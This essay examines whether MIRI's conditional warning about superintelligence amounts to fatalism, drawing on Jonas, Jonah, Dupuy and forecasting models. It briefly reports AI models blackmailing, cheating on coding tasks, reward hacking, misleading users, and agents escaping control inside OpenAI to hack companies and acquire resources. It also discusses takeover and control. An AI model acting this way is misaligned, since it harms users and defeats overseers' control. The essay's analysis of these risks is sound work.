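The second half of the warning varies in strength. *The Problem* (MIRI 2024) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is "the most likely outcome", which is much weaker than "everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares say they never meant their book's title to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink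 that! You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would fault you for leaving that out.

Soares explained to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, how building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. Training rewards good performance, which many different drives would produce. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat well when such foods were scarce. The gap between what people liked and what was good for them became obvious only once they could make Oreos. Soares expects the small oddities of today's AIs to widen in the same way as the systems become more capable. A superintelligence with odd drives would then use the world's resources for its own purposes, and humans would die as a side effect. Engineers would have to make it safe the first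 time, because no one would survive to learn from a failure. The warning therefore assumes both that someone builds a superintelligence and that engineers still cannot choose its drives when they build it.

### What happens if nobody builds it

On another page of the website, *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares address the suspicion that they are simply gloomy. They describe themselves as far keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. They think the future is likely, though not certain, to be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They also think humanity can "hit the brakes on AI development" and, with a lot more time, could put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely.

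Some readers ask *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* The two authors reply that they do, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They object to building it as fast as possible, before anyone understands it. Their advice is to "Back off, and find some saner approach."

These pages are self-descriptions by people who know that critics call them doomers, so we should expect a cheerful tone. But the pages do commit their writers to a low P(D|not B).

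### Why Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom)

Yudkowsky has objected to invented probabilities since at least 2008, when he advised that people should usually not turn a non-numerical hunch into what looks like a numerical probability. He objects to p(doom) for a similar reason. His own sense of the odds is rough, and he thinks forcing such intuitions into a figure may harm a person's thinking. He has sometimes given figures anyway, including the 99.5 percent that journalists often repeat. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

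A colleague of his gives the reason that matters most here, which is that a single number hides the "if". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, was answering a review of the book by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, by multiplying his estimates for five stages:

| Stage | Chance that it averts catastrophe |
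|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% |
| People see near misses and shut the systems down | 60% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The first figure includes the possibility of a global ban, and the fourth is a forecast that people will become alarmed and act. If nobody reacted to the near misses, the same numbers would give about 6.5 percent. Harms thinks the reasoning "we might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" shows why a single vague number is a bad idea. He writes that he and his colleagues "predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

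Yudkowsky's question is a good test for fatalism, since a fatalist can answer only that no such policy exists. Several LessWrong users pointed out problems with using it to replace p(doom). If either of two policies would be enough, neither is necessary. It is also unclear whether he means one government's policy or a treaty among many. Policies usually reduce a risk without removing it, so "prevent" doesn't specify whether he would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, or a 1 percent chance. One user who works on preventing AI takeover said he constantly estimates probabilities, but makes each conditional on assumptions about how the AI behaves and what precautions people take. That seems better than giving up numbers altogether, because it keeps the estimate and states what it depends on.

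### MIRI's turn to politics

MIRI worked mainly on alignment and on building the field around it for about two decades. At the end of 2020, Soares conceded that a research push begun three years earlier had largely failed. In early 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced its turn to policy and public communication.

Bourgon cited the loss of hope in alignment and also explained why politics looked more promising. Since the release of ChatGPT, the public and officials had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader had opened by asking attendees for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other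 plan he knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. One of his colleagues disagreed on the record, saying that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run and that she had little hope for regulation in the next one to three years.

By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was telling donors that "The mission is going well" and asking them for money for the first time in six years. Its staff had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the agreement in detail. The following summer, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described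 its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt.

MIRI sounded more hopeful in autumn 2026 than in 2022, although its forecasts were still grim. It said that "The global conversation on AI has begun", after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in alarm and company heads and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. It also warned that AI agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

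In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with a video for cinemas and plans for outdoor adverts in New York. Bourgon said he wanted people to see what AI companies were signing them up for, "and say no". In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. On this view, the advert makes viewers feel bad about extinction, which they already opposed, and then asks them to stop something else. If rcc is right, MIRI's own advert omits the link between building superintelligence and extinction, which MIRI's defenders accuse critics of ignoring.

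A fatalist might have reason to do some of this. An institute that needs donors has reason to say that things are going well, and people can keep campaigning out of duty after they stop expecting results. Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, and a fatalist might do the same, though Soares also says of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable". The change of strategy is better evidence against fatalism. MIRI's leaders replaced one plan with another because they thought the new one had a better chance of working, and someone who believed that no plan changes the probability of catastrophe could not have made that comparison.

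### When the condition is almost sure to be met

A sceptic might accept all this and still see little practical difference. If companies are nearly certain to build superintelligence, then "everyone dies if anyone builds it" is no more comforting than "everyone dies".

This is right as a forecast. In the earlier treaty example, raising the chance of building from 90 to 99 percent increases the probability of catastrophe from 86 to 94 percent, and few people would feel much better about 94 percent than about certainty.

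Yudkowsky and Soares can make two replies. One is that they don't claim the condition is nearly sure to be met. Harms separates three theses in their book: that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, that humanity may plausibly build it with something like those methods, and that we should take dramatic action to stop until we have better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe only the first as an easy call. This reply has become less useful as superintelligence has come to seem closer. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved to a baseline in which AI rapidly improves itself in 2027, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 on how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz thought that people had changed their forecasts too much.

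The other reply is that they did not issue the warning to comfort anyone. Cutting the chance that superintelligence is built by ten points is worth as much when that chance starts at 99 percent as when it starts at 50. Whether it is built also matters more to people who are more confident that it would be catastrophic. If the other numbers in the treaty example stay the same, the treaty lowers the overall risk by 3 points for someone who puts the probability that superintelligence would be catastrophic at 0.1, by 27 points for someone who puts it at 0.5, and by 54 points for someone who puts it at 0.95. People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone therefore have the most reason to think that a treaty would help, provided they believe that one is possible.

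That last belief depends on why building looks so likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders fail to see the danger, and add: "It's not impossible to stop. It might not even be all that hard." On this account, building is likely because of a mistake that arguments can correct. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes a similar position. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he announced in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", and in the same post urged companies to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. This is odd but consistent, since he was describing what the industry will do if it stays on what he calls the "default path".

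Time is a harder problem for the defence, because a conditional warning is useful only while people can still act on it. Once a smoker's disease is too advanced for quitting to help, his doctor can no longer warn him that he will die unless he quits. The LessWrong user who defended the book's title guessed that a global moratorium would take years to achieve. If that guess and Kokotajlo's baseline are both right, someone will build superintelligence before a moratorium can prevent it, and only a faster measure could make a difference. Yudkowsky and Soares's position could therefore become fatalism about building quite soon, even if their opinions about AI don't change, though the objection does not show that they are fatalists now.

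### Whether anything could prove the warning wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence, and that the theory behind the parables fits any outcome. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world.

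Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or predict that systems as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with friendly models all along. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

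Yudkowsky and Soares offer specific evidence in an online supplement to the book. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour looks human. People blackmail and cheat too, and Grok, the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", was copying a real person's antisemitism. They think the list supports a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

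Soares had given Greenberg an answer to part of this a month earlier. He argued that an AI will be helpful in training whether engineers have taught it to care about the right things or it cares about strange things that happen to overlap with them. We therefore can't tell from ordinary helpfulness which theory is true, and have to look at cases where the theories predict different behavior. He mentioned chatbots that tell psychotic users they are the chosen one, even though the same chatbots, if asked, say that such a person should get some sleep.

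Soares is right about how to compare the theories, but his method also implies that an observation can support a theory only if its absence would have counted against it. Suppose someone gives the strange-drives theory a probability of 0.9, and expects alarming edge cases with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Seeing them should raise the 0.9 to about 0.94, and not seeing them should lower it to about 0.64. If Soares accepts both updates, his theory is testable, and a few years of better-behaved models ought to make him noticeably less worried. If he would instead explain good behaviour as systems learning to hide their drives, the complaint is fair.

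In 2026 the edge cases became more serious. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies, coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This is closer to what they feared than a flattering chatbot is. But Barnett and colleagues had already listed reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, among the most plausible risks. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test is a dramatic example. An event like this can help us choose between the two theories only if each side says beforehand how likely it thinks the event is.

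A further worry, which Barnett and colleagues do not raise, is that nobody ever tests a warning that people heed. If governments ban superintelligence and humanity survives, we will never find out whether the ban was necessary. A smoker who quits and lives to ninety doesn't prove his doctor's warning right either, but we have good reason to believe it because millions of other smokers did not quit. We cannot observe other civilisations that built superintelligence, so evidence for this warning has to come from weaker systems and from theory. That is why Barnett and colleagues are right to insist on predictions about the systems we have.

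An inevitability claim with a date is much easier to refute, since everyone can wait for the date to pass. Mowshowitz expects critics to treat a quiet 2027 as such a refutation. He says people who thought catastrophe was possible that year should lose some credibility if it does not come, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others gave Trump almost none.

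This objection partly succeeds. Evidence from weaker systems can probably justify only so much confidence about a superintelligence, which counts against being nearly certain but much less against stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares say that someone who thinks the odds are fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response, and in the treaty example that person still gets a 27-point reduction in risk. A theory that nobody can test may also be poor science, but that doesn't make it fatalist.

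### Whether safety work still counts

Bentham's Bulldog worried about the strategy readers would take from the book. He wrote that someone who believes we are all going to die is left with "just try to ban it, everything else is futile", whereas he thought the right conclusion was that alignment research is hugely important. One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement similarly predicted that the institute would fail at politics and succeed only in putting people off technical work.

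Harms calls it very strange to say that Yudkowsky and Soares don't want people to take every opportunity to reduce the risk. He works on alignment himself. He thinks the disagreement is about whether safety work on the current path is enough, or whether the world has to brake hard until researchers like him are "less confused and helpless". MIRI hopes above all that a ban would give that research time to catch up. A commenter on its June newsletter (MIRI 2024) asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on the problems a pause was meant to give people time to solve, and another pointed out that it still sponsored some.

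The thesis is worded to apply to superintelligence built with something like today's understanding, so research that transformed our understanding would make the warning inapplicable. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will happen at the present speed. They say that AI engineers fall well short of the operators of Chernobyl, who had a safety manual, which they neglected, and a reactor that scientists understood.

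A hypothetical example shows how a halt and alignment research might depend on each other. Suppose researchers have a 2 percent chance of solving alignment in time without a halt and a 60 percent chance with one, and that doubling the number of researchers raises these chances to 4 and 80 percent. If a halt has a 30 percent chance of happening, the extra researchers add 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2, or 7.4 points, to the chance of success, and 6 of those points come from the case where a halt happens. Somebody with these beliefs would want more alignment research and would also say, truthfully, that it is nearly useless without a halt, but readers may well remember only the second claim.

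But these numbers also show what near-certainty rules out. They leave almost no value in anything that would make superintelligence safer without a halt, and there are serious proposals of that kind. The LessWrong user who defended the book's title lists several that might have merit:

- Somewhat more advanced AIs, used for narrow tasks, could help researchers understand alignment.
- AIs under tight control could automate much of the research.
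- Engineers could keep raising the cost of taking over the world, so that there is no single threshold beyond which an AI wins.

Barnett and colleagues add that people made cars and planes safer by releasing versions and fixing what went wrong, and that language models have become far more controllable in the same way. They see no reason to expect a sudden jump from AIs too weak to resist correction to AIs that can defeat everyone.

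Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good outcome is a narrow target. Somebody could write hundreds of stories in which exactly eight whales, all purple, are left in two hundred years, without making that likely. Most ways the future could go do not lead to eight purple whales, they say, and most do not lead to a superintelligence that is good for humans. But the comparison works only if nobody can steer the outcome. Eight purple whales would be quite likely if a powerful government were breeding them, and AI companies are trying to steer their systems. The dispute is over whether their methods work. Barnett and colleagues say that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts every parameter of a model during training, gives much finer control than evolution had over us.

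The objection still has some force, although it is no longer about fatalism. Someone who thinks catastrophe from superintelligence has a probability of 0.95, and that only a halt will lower it, would be right to put nearly all their effort into a halt. But if the true probability is 0.3 and a few hundred good engineers could lower it to 0.2, the same person would be talking those engineers out of the most useful work available to them, especially if the halt never comes.

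## The view that a catastrophe must be announced as certain to be averted

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of fatalism by pointing to the "if" in their warning. A few philosophers have suspected that such an "if" weakens warnings. On their view, people ignore a disaster they think they can still avoid, so anyone who wants to prevent it has to speak as though it were already settled. The idea grew out of worry about nuclear weapons and the environment. Its best-known defender, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, rejects this simple version and holds a subtler one.

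### Jonas, Jonah and the missing "if"

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology now lets people gamble with the survival of humanity, and that nobody can forecast its distant effects well enough to be sure that a gamble is safe. In such cases he wanted us to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. Anyone who does this will heed many forecasts that never come true, and Jonas defended the people who make them. He wrote that they prophesy doom in order to prevent it, that it would be the height of injustice to mock them later because the worst did not happen, and that their mistake may be to their credit.

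Jonas's defence is fair to a doctor whose patient quits smoking and lives to ninety, but it would also excuse a man who warns every year that Martians are about to invade and says his warnings kept them away. The defence works only if there is some reason to think that harm was coming and that people behaved differently because of the warning.

The biblical prophet Jonah left the "if" out of his warning, though Jonas did not ask prophets to do so. God sends Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh, a great Assyrian city. Jonah first flees by ship, but he eventually goes and delivers a message with a date and no condition: "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown." The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth. God relents, and the city survives. Jonah is furious, and says he fled because he knew that God would be merciful.

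Read literally, Jonah's sentence means that destruction is inevitable. But the king ends his decree by asking who can tell whether God may yet turn from his anger, and he would have had no reason to order a fast if he had believed destruction was certain. He seems to have been counting on the rule in the Book of Jeremiah that God will spare a threatened nation if it gives up its evil ways. The story is therefore weaker support for unconditional warnings than it first appears, because the warning worked on people who did not take it as unconditional.

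In the 1950s, the Austrian-born Jewish philosopher Martin Buber distinguished prophets from apocalyptic writers. A prophet speaks to people who have the power to decide, and what he foretells depends on their decision. Buber thought that even a prophet's flat announcement of disaster contains an unstated alternative. An apocalyptic writer, such as the author of the ancient Jewish book known as 4 Ezra, believes that God fixed the course of history long ago and that the world has grown old, so he reveals a timetable without asking his readers to decide anything. Buber's distinction therefore concerns what speakers think their hearers can do, and the wording of a warning is poor evidence of that. Jonah counts as a prophet despite his wording, although he is an awkward example because he wanted the city to fall.

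### Why a merely possible disaster does not move people

Dupuy set out his theory of "enlightened doomsaying" in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002). He argued that people knew a good deal about the dangers they were creating but did little about them because they did not believe what they knew. The usual explanation is scientific uncertainty, and the usual remedy is the precautionary principle, which tells governments to act before the science is settled, but Dupuy thought disbelief was the real obstacle. A catastrophe seems unreal to people before it happens and an ordinary part of history soon afterwards. He took this point from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who had thought of a war with Germany as both probable and impossible, and was astonished at how easily it became real in 1914.

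The passing of time can make this worse, even for reasonable people. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, retells a fable by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in thick fog on a body of water that might be a pond, a lake or an ocean. He will see the far shore only when he is within a day of it. Each day without land makes it more likely that he is on an ocean, so he should conclude that he has further to go than he thought the day before. With one distribution of sizes that fits the fable, a sailor who has been out for ten days should expect ten more, and one who has been out for a hundred days should expect a hundred more. His estimate of the remaining distance is therefore highest just before the shore appears.

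Dupuy thinks speculators in a financial bubble are in the sailor's position, as was the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who knew that his scheme would collapse but had more reason each year to think it would last. He makes a similar point about climate change, writing that the UN's climate panel has been saying for many years that we have a few years to act, so the edge of the cliff seems to recede as we approach it. If he is right, each year that a warning goes unfulfilled makes its hearers calmer, whether or not the danger has diminished.

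### Two pictures of time

People usually picture the future as a branching tree and think their choices settle which branch becomes real. In this picture, a catastrophe that people prevent was only ever a branch not taken. Dupuy argues that warnings of catastrophe have so little effect because, on this view, the disaster never has to become real.

His other picture, which he calls projected time, has only one future, and nothing else could have happened. Although this resembles fatalism, the single future still depends on how people foresee it, because their reactions to the forecast produce the outcome. A wedding date works a little like this. Guests book trains and ask for time off as though the date were fixed, and the wedding takes place that day because they and the couple all treat it as fixed.

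Dupuy's own example, in his 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, is the French five-year plan. He describes its aim as agreeing on a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to think they could reach it. Everybody then treated that future as a fixed point of reference, although they knew that it depended on what they did. This succeeds only if their reactions to the forecast bring about the future it describes.

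A forecast of a good future tends to fulfil itself, since people work towards what they want. But if people believe a forecast of disaster, they act to prevent the disaster and the forecast turns out false. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) quotes a passage from *The Mark of the Sacred* in which Dupuy names this problem after both Jonas and Jonah. A prophet of doom has to foretell the catastrophe "as though it belonged to an ineluctable future" in order to prevent it, which makes him a false prophet if he succeeds.

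A believed forecast can also fail by coming true too early. Dupuy, drawing on the investor Peter Thiel, points out that if investors believed a forecast of the date capitalism would collapse, they would sell immediately and bring the collapse on early.

### The forecast that comes true

Some simple numbers show when a public forecast can survive its own publication. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that the probability of a catastrophe is *p*, and that people then take precautions in proportion to their alarm. The true risk, once they have reacted, is

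r = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

| Announced risk | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Only an announced probability of 0.5 turns out to be accurate, because setting *p* equal to 0.9 − 0.8*p* gives 1.8*p* = 0.9. Anyone who announces a higher figure exaggerates the risk, and anyone who announces a lower one understates it, even if they would have believed that figure had they kept quiet.

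Two papers in 1954 showed that this result does not depend on the example's particular numbers. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied public predictions in economics, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that change how people vote. They found that if the quantity has fixed limits and people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published. In the example, announcing 0 percent is too low and announcing 100 percent is too high, so some figure in between must be right.

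A correct public forecast may not exist if people's reactions to it change abruptly. Suppose governments will sign a treaty if the forecaster says the catastrophe will happen and do nothing if she says it won't. If the catastrophe is certain without the treaty and impossible with it, both forecasts are false. Letting her announce a probability doesn't necessarily help. If governments sign whenever the announced risk is at least 50 percent, and the treaty cuts the true risk from 90 percent to 10, then the true risk is 10 percent after any forecast of 50 or more and 90 percent after any lower one, so no number she publishes can be correct. This matters for AI because signing a treaty is much closer to an all-or-nothing choice than the combined choices of millions of voters are.

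The table also shows why a forecaster might want to announce certain doom, as Jonah did. The accurate forecast of 50 percent leaves the risk at 50 percent, while announcing certain doom cuts it to 10 percent, so a forecaster who cared only about survival would exaggerate. But this assumes that people keep trying harder as the announced risk approaches 100 percent. If they give up when they hear that doom is certain, the true risk in the last row might be 90 percent instead of 10. Announcing certainty would then be the worst thing she could do, and it would also look like an excellent forecast because the catastrophe would probably happen. Experiments could test how people actually respond.

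### Dupuy's way out

Dupuy does not recommend announcing that a catastrophe is certain. In a note to the 2020 article, he complains that others have attributed to him the claim that we have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if we hold it to be certain, which he calls an absurdity. The claim confuses certainty with necessity. A student waiting for the result of an exam that has already been marked knows that the result is fixed, but she is not certain what it is. Dupuy wants people to think about the future in roughly that way.

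Projected time raises its own difficulty, however. If the one future does not contain the catastrophe, the catastrophe was never possible and people have nothing to fear, but if it does, they can do nothing to prevent it. Dupuy proposes announcing a single future in which the catastrophe both happens, so that it deters, and does not happen, so that people keep hope. He borrows the idea of superposition from quantum mechanics but does not take the analogy far. For something like a nuclear war, the weight of the catastrophe in this future should be as small as possible.

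Dupuy explains this with near misses. He writes that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, concluded that deterrence had failed and that we had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the close calls may have protected us by keeping people from growing complacent. His daughter once flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same flight vanished at sea, and he says the fear he felt afterwards was unlike any he would have felt if she had flown a month earlier. A near miss makes a disaster that did not happen feel present, and he would like a prophecy of doom to have the same effect.

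It is hard to say how much the superposition adds to a small probability that people take very seriously. Suppose that in the earlier example each percentage point of announced risk cut the true risk by eight points, down to a minimum of 10 percent. An announcement of 10 percent would then be accurate, and people would be as safe as they are in the table when certain doom is announced. This seems close to what Dupuy wants, an audience that a small chance can frighten. He would object that probabilities apply when either one outcome or the other happens, while his future contains both. That fits his picture of time, but a reader who does not accept the picture has little reason to prefer the superposition to the probability.

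### The collapse theorists

Dupuy most sharply criticises people who might seem to be his allies. In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published a French bestseller on how industrial civilisation could collapse, and a movement called collapsology grew up around such ideas. Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, wrote in 2019 that the collapse of world society was certain by around 2030, and that even the most powerful people could now change the fatal course only marginally.

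Cochet comes very close to fatalism, since he thinks the probability of collapse hardly depends on what anybody does. Dupuy thinks the collapse theorists' cause is just, because nobody can rule out the collapse of industrial society, but he objects that they announce a fixed future and stop there. They may believe what they say, but he thinks it more likely that they do not realise they can help people escape the catastrophe by influencing public opinion. In Dupuy's view, they quote Jonas but miss his point, because Jonas's prophet predicts a catastrophe so that it will not happen. By announcing collapse as certain, they spread panic and discourage people from acting, which makes collapse more likely.

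Dupuy says that optimists do similar damage, because people who are sure that humanity always muddles through don't bother to take precautions. Their inaction tends to refute their forecast, whereas the pessimists' inaction tends to confirm theirs. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote after the Second World War that whoever regards a coming war as certain helps to bring it about, and whoever regards peace as certain grows careless and leads us into war without meaning to. Jaspers thought that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally. His position is consistent with giving conditional warnings.

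### What a conditional warning gives up

Dupuy himself gives an example that makes conditional warnings look attractive. Bison Futé, the French road traffic service, tells drivers how bad traffic will be if they do not change their plans. Some of them then leave earlier or take another route, so the roads are clearer than the announcement suggested. Nobody thinks the service was wrong. Dupuy agrees that this raises no logical problem, and adds that the service does not aim to be a prophet.

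In the numerical example, a conditional forecaster would say that the risk is 90 percent if people ignore the danger and 10 percent if they do all they can. That stays true however they react, because it gives the risk for each response without predicting which one they will choose. The difficulty returns if someone asks for her overall probability of doom, since the right answer may depend on how people respond to it. Most people's answers have too little effect to matter, but the most prominent forecasters cannot be sure this is true of theirs.

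The warning may lose force. Dupuy's argument implies that hearers will treat the disaster as a possible future that won't happen. They may also assume that someone else will keep the condition from being met. A driver can decide alone to leave earlier, but no single citizen can ensure that nobody builds superintelligence, so hearers can easily take "if anyone builds it" to be about other people.

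The "if" is also easily lost as the warning spreads. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies the history of industry, describes how careful writers hedge their scenarios while activists, journalists and novelists drop the conditions, sometimes to tell a better story. He says the most careful writers on AI doom still hedge, which he thinks also conveniently keeps events from proving them wrong. His example is the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Many readers took the title as a prediction, and its authors had to add a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year, while their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. They had chosen the title themselves, so popularisers were not solely responsible for the misreading.

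### Honesty, trust and the disaster that never came

An obvious objection to feigned certainty is that it is a lie. Dupuy almost admits this about the lone prophet, who he says uses a trick. The prophet pretends to read a future that is already written, but he has in fact worked out how his audience will react and chosen a future that their reactions will produce. Dupuy adds that the trick works better if the audience does not know about it. The forecast comes true, so the prophet deceives his audience about how he arrived at it. But he still treats them as something to steer, and they would have good reason to be angry if they found out.

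Dupuy prefers a more democratic version, in which the group takes the prophet's role and openly agrees to treat a particular future as fixed. This deceives nobody, but it may not frighten anybody either. The French planners could agree on growth and work for it without fear, whereas enlightened doomsaying depends on a fear that people may not feel once they know they all agreed to feel it. Publishing the theory creates a similar problem, because readers who learn that prophets of doom ought to sound certain will discount the next one who does.

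The effect of lost trust is easier to estimate. In the table, a forecaster who announces certain doom leaves a true risk of 10 percent, so nine times out of ten the disaster does not come and she looks foolish. Suppose another danger arrives a few years later and people react half as strongly to her. Announcing certain doom then leaves a risk of 50 percent, and the chance of surviving both dangers is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. With an honest forecaster who said 50 percent each time and kept everyone's trust, the chance would be only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If people ignored the exaggerator completely the second time, it would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. So exaggeration can give better odds than honesty even after some loss of trust, but it is a large gamble for a speaker who may need people to listen again.

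Jonas's forecasters have a related problem even when they are honest, because an averted disaster looks much like a false alarm. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, lists the millennium bug among predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. The bug was a flaw in how computers stored dates, and people feared it would cause widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing it, so the quiet New Year does not by itself show that the fears were baseless. The better evidence for scepticism is that countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures.

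Landau-Taylor's own history contains a clearer case, the 1970s fear that industrial pollution would make the world uninhabitable, which he counts among the apocalypses that never arrived. He also says that engineers developed scrubbers and better landfills and that most wealthy countries made industry use them. He takes this as proof that industry could solve the problem, while Jonas would presumably have asked whether governments would have acted without the alarm. Both may be partly right, since pollution on its own was never likely to end the world.

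People do not usually investigate whether a predicted catastrophe was a real danger. Landau-Taylor estimates that the public gives an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then loses interest. If he is right, a warning about AI that governments heeded would eventually look as dated as the fear of the millennium bug, and people might then drop the precautions that kept them safe.

Finally, hearers may believe the prophet and give up. Dupuy can't dismiss this objection, because he makes it himself against the collapse theorists. Their announcement differs from Jonah's mainly in what the speakers hope to achieve, which hearers can't observe directly.

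### Does anyone warn about AI in Jonah's way?

It is hard to find a prominent writer on AI who recommends sounding more certain than one is, though some do sound certain. In his "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky does not say that readers could avert catastrophe by stopping the companies. Konstantinou recalls in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that when a podcast host asked Yudkowsky for advice to the young, he told them not to expect a long life. According to Shariatmadari, Yudkowsky also once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". These look like a pessimist's sincere forecasts, and the last was wrong. Shariatmadari fairly adds that someone can be an overconfident, inconsistent, serial doom-monger and still be right.

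The book he wrote with Soares predicts catastrophe only under a condition. Konstantinou quotes its explanation that, in its story of an AI that exterminates humanity, only the ending is a prediction, and that it holds only "if a story like it is allowed to begin." Soares compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the sensible thing is to shout at the driver to stop, and passengers do that because they think the car can still stop.

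MIRI shares Dupuy's suspicion of hedging. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports MIRI's view that the public is tired of carefully managed messages and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly and without ambivalence. But it also says that MIRI and its more moderate critics honestly believe what they say, and that each side happens to think its own message is better publicity. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky says that someone at some point has to say what is actually happening "and then see how the world responds," whereas a person using Dupuy's trick would work out the response before speaking.

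Others are more tentative still. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Although he presented this only as a possibility, Aleteia's *Should we be afraid of AI destroying us in the next decade?* (2026) replied that such a claim brings to mind every apocalyptic warning ever made. It mentioned the millennium bug and advised readers to trust in God, while agreeing that people should try to stop dangerous AI.

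Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, makes the most direct comparison between Yudkowsky and Jonah. His February 2026 essay for Religion News Service, *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, discusses the science writer Adam Becker's critical review in The Atlantic of the book Yudkowsky co-wrote. Johnson writes that Yudkowsky may be a prophet of doom but that, as with Jonah, predicting people's destruction only makes them more devoted. He means that warnings make AI seem powerful and inevitable, so some hearers decide to build it themselves to keep it in the right hands. Johnson says that AI doomsaying, like religious prophecy, tends to have an "if" clause, and he does not accuse Yudkowsky of leaving it out.

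This comparison with the Bible is a little off. The people of Nineveh became devoted to the God who threatened them, and as part of that devotion they gave up the conduct that had put them in danger. The hearers Johnson has in mind become devoted to the dangerous thing and do more of it, whereas AI companies that behaved like Nineveh would have stopped.

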